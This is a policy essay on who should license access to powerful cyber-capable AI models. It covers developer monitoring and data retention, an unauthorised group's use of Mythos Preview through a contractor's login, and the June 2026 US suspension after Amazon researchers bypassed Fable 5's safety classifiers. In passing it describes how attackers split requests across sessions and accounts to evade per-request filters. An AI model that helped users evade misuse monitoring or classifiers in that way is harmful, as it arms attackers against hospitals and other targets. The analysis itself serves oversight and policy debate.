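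The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to anyone choosing which organisations get access. It argues that so many organisations need to defend themselves that any list will omit some, whether a company or a regulator draws it up. The institute says Glasswing still favoured large, well-known organisations after it expanded, and many of the same ones were among the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, the institute argues, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds. Without the model, the bank loses that advantage, however competent its staff are.

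The institute also doubts that choosing who gets access keeps much from attackers. It cites tests by Aisle, a start-up that repairs software flaws, in which all eight models detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But Aisle ran the models on the relevant code. Searching an entire operating system is much harder, and Mythos may be ahead at that. The tests also weaken the institute's own complaint, since an excluded bank can download the same cheap models as an attacker.

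Developers can reduce the problem by letting people apply instead of picking them, as both companies now do for their lower tiers. A licensor that admits everyone who passes a check of identity and purpose doesn't have to rank applicants by public value, but security becomes a greater concern because each new member is another possible leak. When Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations to Mythos in the spring of 2026, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, according to the policy institute CEPA. Developers still select the members of the most restricted tiers, which requires knowing whose protection would help the most people.

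### From a suspicious request to a ban

When a licensor admits a user, it is predicting how that user will behave. Monitoring lets the licensor check the prediction, and the developer has monitoring evidence that no government collects for itself.

Suppose a thief steals the login of an engineer at an insurance company and uses it to attack a hospital with Fable 5. Automated filters check each request as it arrives and can block an obviously harmful one, so an experienced thief will split the attack into requests that an ordinary engineer might make. The thief asks for a list of the hospital's public servers in one session, a script that tests logins in another, and help sorting a large set of files in a third, from a different account.

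The attack becomes visible only when someone puts the requests together. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that analyses each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. The company therefore stores the exchanges for a time, and automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. In the insurance case, these systems might detect that the engineer's account had become active at unusual hours and that requests from a second account concerned the same hospital.

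A flag like this is only a reason to look more closely, because the hospital may have hired the insurer's security team to test its network. Human reviewers can distinguish real misuse from false alarms, for example by reading the surrounding conversation or asking the customer. If they conclude it is an attack, the developer can close the accounts and tell the insurer to replace the stolen login. The developer can also keep the records longer than usual while it investigates. The government may not know about any of this unless the developer reports it, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

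It is harder to say how often the process succeeds. Anthropic wrote in September that over a few months it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents did destructive things on their own. It did not say there how many cases it had found, how long they took to find, or how many flags were false alarms. There are good reasons to expect linked records to reveal more than single requests, but that statement doesn't include enough information to calculate how much more. Even a count of banned accounts would leave out the misuse the company missed.

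### Thirty days of records

To make this kind of detection possible, Anthropic began on 9 June 2026 to keep all requests to Fable 5, and the model's responses, for at least 30 days. The change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic had processed their requests without storing them. Anthropic told its customers that the rule also applied to those who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Users of its consumer plans noticed no difference, because the company already stored their conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that by November the 30-day minimum was the default for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

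Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because of the requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers, change contracts and audit the new supplier. Some rules also limit who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. The requirement was meant to catch attackers, but it also kept out some of their targets, including banks and hospitals, which are among the defenders with the most to gain from a powerful model.

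In September, less than three months after the rule began, Anthropic offered these customers an alternative. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store the records in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic, but they send any flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that nobody at Anthropic reads these flags, so the customer needs its own staff to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models for their internal work with no retention, though Anthropic's real-time filters stay on and the company can withdraw this permission. OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, its own way of monitoring without keeping customers' data, in August.

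Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. How it affects what Anthropic knows depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen a bank's login, the bank's security team is probably the best judge of a strange request, because it can ask the employee directly. If the employee or the organisation itself is the attacker, the warning may go to the attacker. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether its systems may compare records from different customers, which would be necessary to catch a thief who used three companies' logins for one attack.

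The episode weakens one part of the case for having developers license access. Even though developers run the model, what they know about its users depends on contracts, and large customers had those contracts changed within one summer.

### Where usage data runs out

Developers have limited information about several groups of users, including customers who keep their own records and people who reach a model through a cloud company that resells it. Anthropic's retention rule partly fixes this because it applies on every platform, but a stored request doesn't necessarily come with a verified name.

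Developers know less about users who reach the model through another company's product. A legal research service may send Claude questions from thousands of lawyers, but Anthropic's contract is with the service. Anthropic also allows some of these products to offer zero retention to their own business customers. When a customer chooses it, Anthropic has no direct relationship with the users and no stored record of what they asked.

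Users can also divide an attack between developers. Someone could plan an intrusion with one company's model, write the code with another's and sort the stolen data with a third's. Each developer would see only part of the attack, and the method that links accounts within a company can't link them across companies unless the companies share data. A person whom Anthropic bans can apply to OpenAI, which won't know about the ban unless someone tells it. Pathogen laboratories avoid this problem because every approved person has a single number and the government learns of each termination, but there is no equivalent system for AI users.

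Developers can't see what people do with a downloadable model on their own computers, so the most careful attackers have a strong reason to use one if it is capable enough. As the gap between open and closed models narrows, developers' usage data will cover a smaller share of dangerous use. Governments don't see these private requests either, but they may detect the attack itself, because victims call the police and intelligence agencies monitor hostile networks.

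A developer's records also cover only the conversation. The developer can see that a user asked for working exploit code, but not whether anyone ran the code against a hospital. With pathogens, more steps separate the conversation from any harm, because a user who has read the answer still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. The state can monitor some of these. In 2024 the pathogen programme carried out 196 inspections, approved 231 transfers of dangerous materials, and received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the material in the other case. Developers have no comparable figures, though these cover only people who work within the system.

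Developers also depend on users to learn what benefits access has produced. Mozilla announced in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic could see Mozilla's requests, but it needed Mozilla to tell it which reported flaws were real and whether they had been fixed. A licensor that wants to know if it admitted the right organisations has to ask them for results, which is one reason the Comcast proposal would require participants to share what they learn.

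### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most restricted model, a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to it without the company's approval. Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, and the other accounts draw on Bloomberg's.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside evaluation contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that they made their guess using details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The three accounts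 are compatible because the group used the guess to find the model and the contractor's login to access it.

The access was probably real, because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond that vendor. The claim that the group was merely curious and did no hacking has much weaker support, the word of a person familiar with the matter. Outsiders can't check that claim, but Anthropic could if its records cover the vendor's environment.

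When Bloomberg published, the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks and still had access. Either Anthropic's monitoring had not revealed the intruders, or the company had not yet managed to remove them. Monitoring could have missed them because their requests came through a contractor with permission to use the model, and if they really avoided hacking, a system that looks for attacks had little to find. State vetting would not necessarily have done better, since an FBI check on the contractor's employee would have helped only if that person already had a record.

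David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". He said Anthropic had admitted about 40 companies, but thousands of people within them probably had access. He also thought that China must already have got in, though his only evidence was the ease of this intrusion. His point about numbers is stronger. The pathogen programme approves individuals, so it has a list of 8,902 names, whereas Glasswing admitted organisations and let them decide which employees could use the model. Anthropic has since capped how many people each organisation may enrol in its higher tiers. This brings its approach closer to the pathogen programme's, but the cap doesn't stop enrolled users from sharing a login.

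### Facts that need both sets of records

Only developers have users' requests, the model's responses and the patterns that connect one account to another. They lack the police files, immigration records and intelligence on foreign services that governments hold, and governments also know better which systems a country can't do without. Settling a difficult case often requires comparing what each side knows.

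If an approved security firm asks a model how to disable a particular pump controller, the request will seem to the developer to fit the firm's business, since testers often ask such questions. A water regulator may know that no utility has hired the firm but not know about the request, so neither the developer nor the regulator has enough reason to act. The same problem arises when a banned user reappears at another company under a new name, or when the police investigate an attack without knowing which model wrote the code.

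The pathogen programme suggests a way to combine what developers and governments know without either handing over whole files. The laboratory confirms that a person needs access, the FBI searches its databases, and the deciding department receives a finding. A developer could similarly submit the names of applicants for its most dangerous tier and receive a yes or no. In 2024 the FBI's system handled several thousand people, about as many individuals as OpenAI set out to admit to its programme.

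Under this arrangement, the developer could not tell rejected applicants why they were refused, because it would never have seen the reasons. Someone refused access to pathogens can appeal in writing within 180 days but remains barred in the meantime. None of the four people who appealed in 2024 succeeded. In the pathogen programme's first two years, however, the FBI reversed six of the 20 contested restrictions, so an appeal can matter to someone whose job depends on access.

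Sharing developers' usage data with governments would be harder than submitting names for an FBI check. Applicants have agreed to disclose most of what a list of names contains, but usage data includes material such as a bank's source code and a law firm's questions about its clients. Some of those customers would not let even Anthropic keep that data for 30 days.

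## How fast each side can act, as the June 2026 suspension showed

A licensor sometimes has to act on what it knows within hours. The US government acted on 12 June 2026, about a day after hearing that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, without government permission, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

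### What each side knew at the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and route them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It offered Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, to the Project Glasswing members who already had Mythos Preview.

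Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass without finding one, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short testing window. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. It also set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small failure would not expose the most dangerous abilities.

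It is less clear what American officials had agreed to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among those who tested the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic, who said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received explicit approval. Officials may have thought that they had only raised no objection, which is weaker than approving.

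According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources said the government had called this release the first test case for Executive Order 14409. But the order was only a week old and its voluntary framework was not due until August, so Anthropic was being tested on an incomplete procedure.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of Mythos users. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So when Amazon's report arrived, some officials already distrusted Anthropic and had a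 response ready.

### Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 in its first days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors.

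*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) adds that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. If so, Jassy's warning came about less by chance. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

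Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials with concerns on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies that anyone had done this, and nobody has published supporting evidence from the other five. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does confirm that Amazon researchers wrote the report behind the order.

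### The order and the shutdown

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt that it had "proof". There is no public account of what the NSA checked or how long it took.

The two sides describe the next few hours differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific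 and far less serious than one that would remove all the safeguards, but he did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties but did not give specific details of the security concern.

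The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by cutting off everyone's access to the two models, which it did by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

### How the models came back

Talks began the next day. Quartz (2026) reports that in Saturday's calls Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, while Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, represented Anthropic. Senior technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday. As Herrera and Nolan understood it, the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, partly because officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

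The eventual fix was more modest, a new classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned for users around the world. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick ties the decision to Anthropic's commitments on security and on reporting malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic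 breaks those commitments or if circumstances change.

The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who had access, because Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5 and could restore it to American ones alone. It could not yet do the same for Fable 5's public users. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June, while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

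### What the bypass proved

Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how much one successful bypass reveals. On 12 June the company said that the bypass technique had identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Its later, slightly less reassuring account added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

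Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had let through only requests of a mostly harmless kind that the company blocked as a precaution, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

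Officials thought Anthropic would not take a warning seriously. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and another told Axios that the company knew someone could bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused. A White House official quoted by IAPP called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

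Most of these accounts come from anonymous people describing phone calls, so outsiders can't tell from them how cooperative Anthropic was. The charge that Anthropic knew a bypass was possible is true but weak, because Anthropic said so publicly on the day of the release and every developer's safeguards can be bypassed.

Officials did have a better technical argument. One told Axios that they did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. GPT-5.5 may find the same flaws as Fable 5, but an attacker who defeats all of Fable 5's safeguards gets Mythos 5, which defeating GPT-5.5's safeguards can't provide. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, but not how hard it would be to find a technique that defeats all of the safeguards. Still, the government could have known about that risk before the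 launch, from its own tests and from UK AISI's partial success. The risk was a reason to object before 9 June, and Amazon's narrow result added little to it.

Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, sided with Anthropic, which had privately shown her Amazon's report before the order. She runs the security company Luta Security, advises the Commerce Department on a technical committee, and helped renegotiate an international agreement on exports of hacking software. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used software with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and she saw the results as the ordinary work of defending a system. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote on X, as Ma (2026) reported in *'It's not a jailbreak'*.

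Her technical reading fits Anthropic's retests, but she saw only what Anthropic chose to show her, and she would not have seen any classified assessment by the NSA. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but Anthropic blocked the technique almost every time. She also predicted that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. This was closer to what happened, since the new classifier interferes with more of their debugging.

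The bypass doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already removed that model's hacking safeguards for its vetted partners, leaving them none to bypass. Concern about foreign access explains it better. Albergotti reported, from one anonymous source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls. If the suspicion was a real reason for the order, Anthropic spent the afternoon of 12 June addressing the wrong concern, and a new classifier for Fable 5 would not have resolved the suspicion about Mythos either.

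### CAISI's part and the review that Commerce skipped

CAISI was the obvious body to settle the technical argument. According to Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI had tested several versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For Fable 5, Anthropic's statement of 12 June refers only to "the US government" as a tester, so it doesn't establish how much of the testing CAISI did.

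On 14 July the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the order. Kessler is the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order rested on a phone call and said that officials had evaluated the risks of letting the model spread. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessment.

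It is unclear from Kessler's answer whether CAISI had examined Amazon's bypass before Lutnick signed the letter. CAISI might have assessed the model's general hacking ability weeks earlier. Officials could have used that assessment to judge how dangerous a complete failure of the safeguards could be, but not whether one had occurred. The White House official who spoke to Cai and Haslett credited the NSA, not CAISI, with reviewing Amazon's findings.

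CAISI's role after the order is clearer. Anthropic says that its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary, not a published CAISI report. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the shutdown, and their judgement would have been more useful on 12 June.

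Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application alongside Commerce. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Kessler said such a letter doesn't require the other departments' formal sign-off. This helps explain how the government moved so quickly. It also meant that no department outside Commerce had to formally examine the evidence before Anthropic's customers lost access, although Treasury and White House officials had discussed it.

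Two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives doubted that Commerce could skip this step. They asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology as subject to control. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, and whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Commerce had used powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems.

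### Stopping, selecting and repairing

The episode gives unusually precise times for each step.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Jassy's call with Bessent to the Commerce letter | About one day |
| From the letter to the worldwide shutdown | Under five hours |
| From the letter to the partial return of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| From the letter to the end of the controls | 18 days |
| From the letter to the return of Fable 5 | 19 days |

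The government took a day to decide, and Anthropic, the only party able to switch the models off, did so within hours of receiving a legal order. The government could act this quickly only because the developer was within its jurisdiction and willing to obey. It could not have done the same with a downloadable model or a Chinese one.

Neither side could stop access selectively. Lutnick's letter distinguished users by nationality, which Anthropic did not know. A better-designed order might have required Anthropic to send every request about software security to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the classifier. Fable 5 already passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have been able to widen that rule quickly while leaving lawyers and translators with Fable 5. But the government had used export controls, which determine who may receive a technology and are poorly suited to adjusting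 a classifier.

A developer can act much more precisely when its users are few and known. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, some weeks before the suspension, the government had asked the company to end a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. No other customer had to lose access. The government suspected the user, and Anthropic could act on that suspicion because it had a list of accounts and could close one of them.

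The repair took far longer than the shutdown, and only Anthropic could train and install the new classifier it required. Amazon supplied the evidence and government staff tested the result. It is unknown how much of the 18 days the engineering took, because Anthropic and the government were also negotiating conditions.

Anthropic could act within hours, but it had not acted before the order because it had read Amazon's report and judged the finding minor. If the company was right, leaving Fable 5 online was the better decision and customers lost the model for nothing. If it was wrong, its speed would not have helped, because it saw no emergency. Developers can also be slow when they don't know what is happening, as when unauthorised people used Mythos Preview in April.

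### Acting fast on thin evidence

A fast decision is most defensible when waiting could be disastrous and the action is easy to reverse. Suppose officials believe there is a one in twenty chance that a bypass exposes everything a model can do. They might reasonably stop access for a day while testers try the technique on other models. The same chance is a much weaker reason for an 18-day suspension, particularly once the test results are reassuring. Officials should therefore need stronger evidence to justify a longer suspension.

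On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could match the ability shown in the report. The government's own testers could have checked this over the weekend by repeating the exercise, but whether they did is not public. The controls on Fable 5 nevertheless stayed in place until 30 June.

How much harm those days did is also uncertain. CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt defenders while leaving attackers free to use Chinese models with fewer safeguards. It probably did hurt Glasswing members who were using Mythos 5 to repair software, though they still had other models, including Opus 4.8. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) pointed out in a letter of 3 August that the shares of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors may have expected the company to gain customers, but its share price doesn't measure how many customers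 left.

One episode can't establish how quickly governments and developers usually act, and this one was unusual. Relations were already bad. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging the label in court. It was also the first time the US government had intervened to limit the release of a leading AI model, so neither side had experience with the process. A government and a developer that trusted each other might have settled the matter in an afternoon call. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept the models running for Americans, which would have made the order less disruptive without strengthening the case for it.

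The case also doesn't show whether the order prevented any harm. Nobody has reported an attack that used Amazon's technique, but that could be because the technique was useless to attackers or because the shutdown came in time. Because the bypass was apparently minor, the time Anthropic took to fix it is a poor guide to how long a universal bypass would take to fix.

### Ordinary licences and rules

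The usual procedures are much slower than an "is-informed" letter. US export regulations give officials up to 90 days to decide an ordinary licence application or pass it to the president. If Anthropic had applied on 12 June for permission to serve foreigners, the deadline would have been 10 September, ten weeks after Fable 5 returned. Many applications take less time, but an AI model would be an unfamiliar product with, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of users. Officials could not have examined the foreign users individually.

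More staff might shorten the wait. In his prepared testimony of 14 July, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for $11.7 million and 38 positions to add engineers and other technical experts who help decide licence applications and support enforcement. He did not mention AI models there, and the new staff would also have to deal with chips, machine tools and everything else the bureau controls.

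Writing a general rule takes longer still. An agency ordinarily publishes a draft, collects public comments and considers them before issuing the final version. For a major rule this commonly takes more than a year, although agencies can move faster in an emergency. Open models follow closed ones so closely that a rule naming Fable 5 would probably have taken effect after anyone could download a comparable model.

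Rulemaking works better for setting procedures than for regulating particular models, because a procedure can stay useful when the models change. The senators asked the administration to set out in advance what notice a company would get, how it could submit technical evidence, how soon officials would decide, and what would justify emergency action. A rule that answered these questions could take a year to write and still let officials act in a day. In July, though, Kessler had told a Republican congressman who questioned his bureau's policies that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

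## Who answers for an access decision

A developer may have no right to decide who should have an account, even if it can close one within hours and knows better than any official how it was used. The case for leaving access decisions to developers rests on the inference that because they know most, they should decide. Political philosophers have debated that inference for decades, though usually about governments and voters.

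### Expertise and the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls this step the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but asks anyone who claims power on that ground, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor can be correct that a patient should stop drinking and still have no right to throw out the patient's alcohol. Estlund thinks that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He argues that rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and because the experts may share a bias that nobody has noticed. The likely bias among AI developers is obvious, since many of the people who know a model best own part of the company that sells it.

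Developers can reply that Estlund's question is about giving orders, and that a company that turns down an applicant isn't giving any. A locksmith can refuse to sell lock picks to a stranger without first persuading the stranger. This is a good answer to rejected applicants, but not to people whose houses the locksmith's approved customers break into. Knowledge still matters on Estlund's account, because he defends democratic procedures partly on the grounds that they tend to do better than chance. A public licensing body that decided no better than a coin toss would therefore have a weak claim too.

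In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a person has authority over you if following their instructions would make you better at doing what you already have reason to do. A guide's order to turn back binds hikers if they avoid more avalanches by obeying the guide than by judging the snow themselves. On this account, a government can have authority over some people and some matters but not others. Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and a developer could make the same argument about officials who want to adjust its filters.

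However, Raz also required the instructions to rest on the reasons of the people who must follow them. The guide may turn the hikers back because of the snow, but not because a hotel in the valley pays a commission. Anthropic acts on a reason the hospital shares if it refuses access because thieves could easily steal the hospital's login, but not if it refuses because a bigger customer wants the computing capacity. The hospital gets the same rejection in both cases.

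Stephen Darwall has probably given the best reply to Raz. He argues that if you would do well to follow someone's instructions, you have a reason to follow them, but that doesn't give the other person standing to demand it. A good financial adviser can't fine you for ignoring the advice. Raz's theory also supports a role for governments. He thought that states often have authority because they can coordinate people who would otherwise work against each other, and no developer can coordinate its rivals' access lists. A follower of Raz might let each developer decide how to detect misuse and have a public body write the admission rules for all of them.

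In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli objects to governments handing prisons, welfare offices and other public work to private organisations. Following Kant, she argues that nobody may settle other people's rights and duties by private judgement, however wise. Only an institution that acts in everyone's name, under rules that hold its staff to that role, may settle them. A contract with the state doesn't turn a company into such an institution, because no contract foresees every case and the company fills the gaps with its own judgement. Her objection would apply to AI developers even if they had no bias and made no mistakes.

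A developer can answer that the state never delegated anything to it. A prison company detains people using a power that first belonged to the public, whereas Anthropic built Mythos itself and is choosing its customers. But deciding which water companies may repair their systems before attackers get the same tool looks more like rationing a vaccine than selling software. The developer has a better argument from timing, because in April 2026 there was no public process that could have taken over Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, and releasing the model to everyone or to no one would also have been a private decision. Kant allowed people to act on their own judgement where no public authority exists yet, provided that they are prepared to join one. A developer could defend its control of access as a stopgap in the same way, but it would then have to help build the public process and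 give way to it.

Cordelli's argument also applies to officials, because a civil servant who picks favourites without a settled rule is imposing a private judgement.

### Four tests

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, offered a widely used definition of what it takes to be answerable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For access licensing, this yields four tests:

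- The licensor publishes its criteria before it decides. Bovens's definition doesn't mention criteria, but a forum can hardly judge an explanation without a standard to judge it by.
- It gives reasons to the people it refuses or removes.
- Those people can appeal to someone other than the person who made the decision. This goes a little further than Bovens, whose forum need not be able to reverse anything.
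- The licensor suffers some consequence if it decides badly.

An appeal corrects only wrongful refusals. If a licensor approves a criminal, that applicant won't complain, and the hospital they attack may never learn which model they used. For wrongful approvals, consequences for the licensor matter most.

### The companies' programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI do best at publishing their criteria, at least for their lower tiers. Someone applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can read in advance what evidence the company wants. The first members of Project Glasswing had no such criteria to read, because Anthropic picked them. Four Comcast employees wrote in a paper for Aspen Digital that firms left out have to guess "whether they were overlooked due to risk, relevance, or relationships", while a competitor with access gains an advantage that can sway customers.

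Anthropic does worse on the other tests. It can end access at its sole discretion, so it need not give a reason, and a rejected applicant can only ask Anthropic again. The consequences it faces depend on who is complaining. When large customers objected to its 30-day storage rule, it offered them an alternative in less than three months. A two-person security firm that it wrongly shuts out can do little more than complain publicly.

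The Comcast paper proposes replacing private selection with something like coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw gives the manufacturer time to repair it before publishing. Before this became customary, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and some manufacturers denied them. A team founded at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s began coordinating between the two sides. Its practices grew into international standards, and researchers eventually got legal protection and paid rewards. The paper argues that AI access could develop similarly if a public framework specified who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order organisations get access, who convenes the process, and who defines the rules.

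Answers to these five questions would help a telephone company learn how to apply, but none of the questions covers what an applicant can do about a wrong decision. Under the last question, the authors call for terms of use, thresholds for misuse and penalties fixed in advance, which all bind users but not the people who decide who gets access. A framework could answer all five questions and still pass only the test of published criteria.

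### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

The US government's part in choosing users became much more visible on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. The limits applied to the whole series, from the flagship, Sol, to the cheapest model, Luna.

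AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that these were partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI was responsible for choosing the customers if it just sent the government a copy of its list, but officials had the final choice if they could remove names. There is no public account of whether they removed any.

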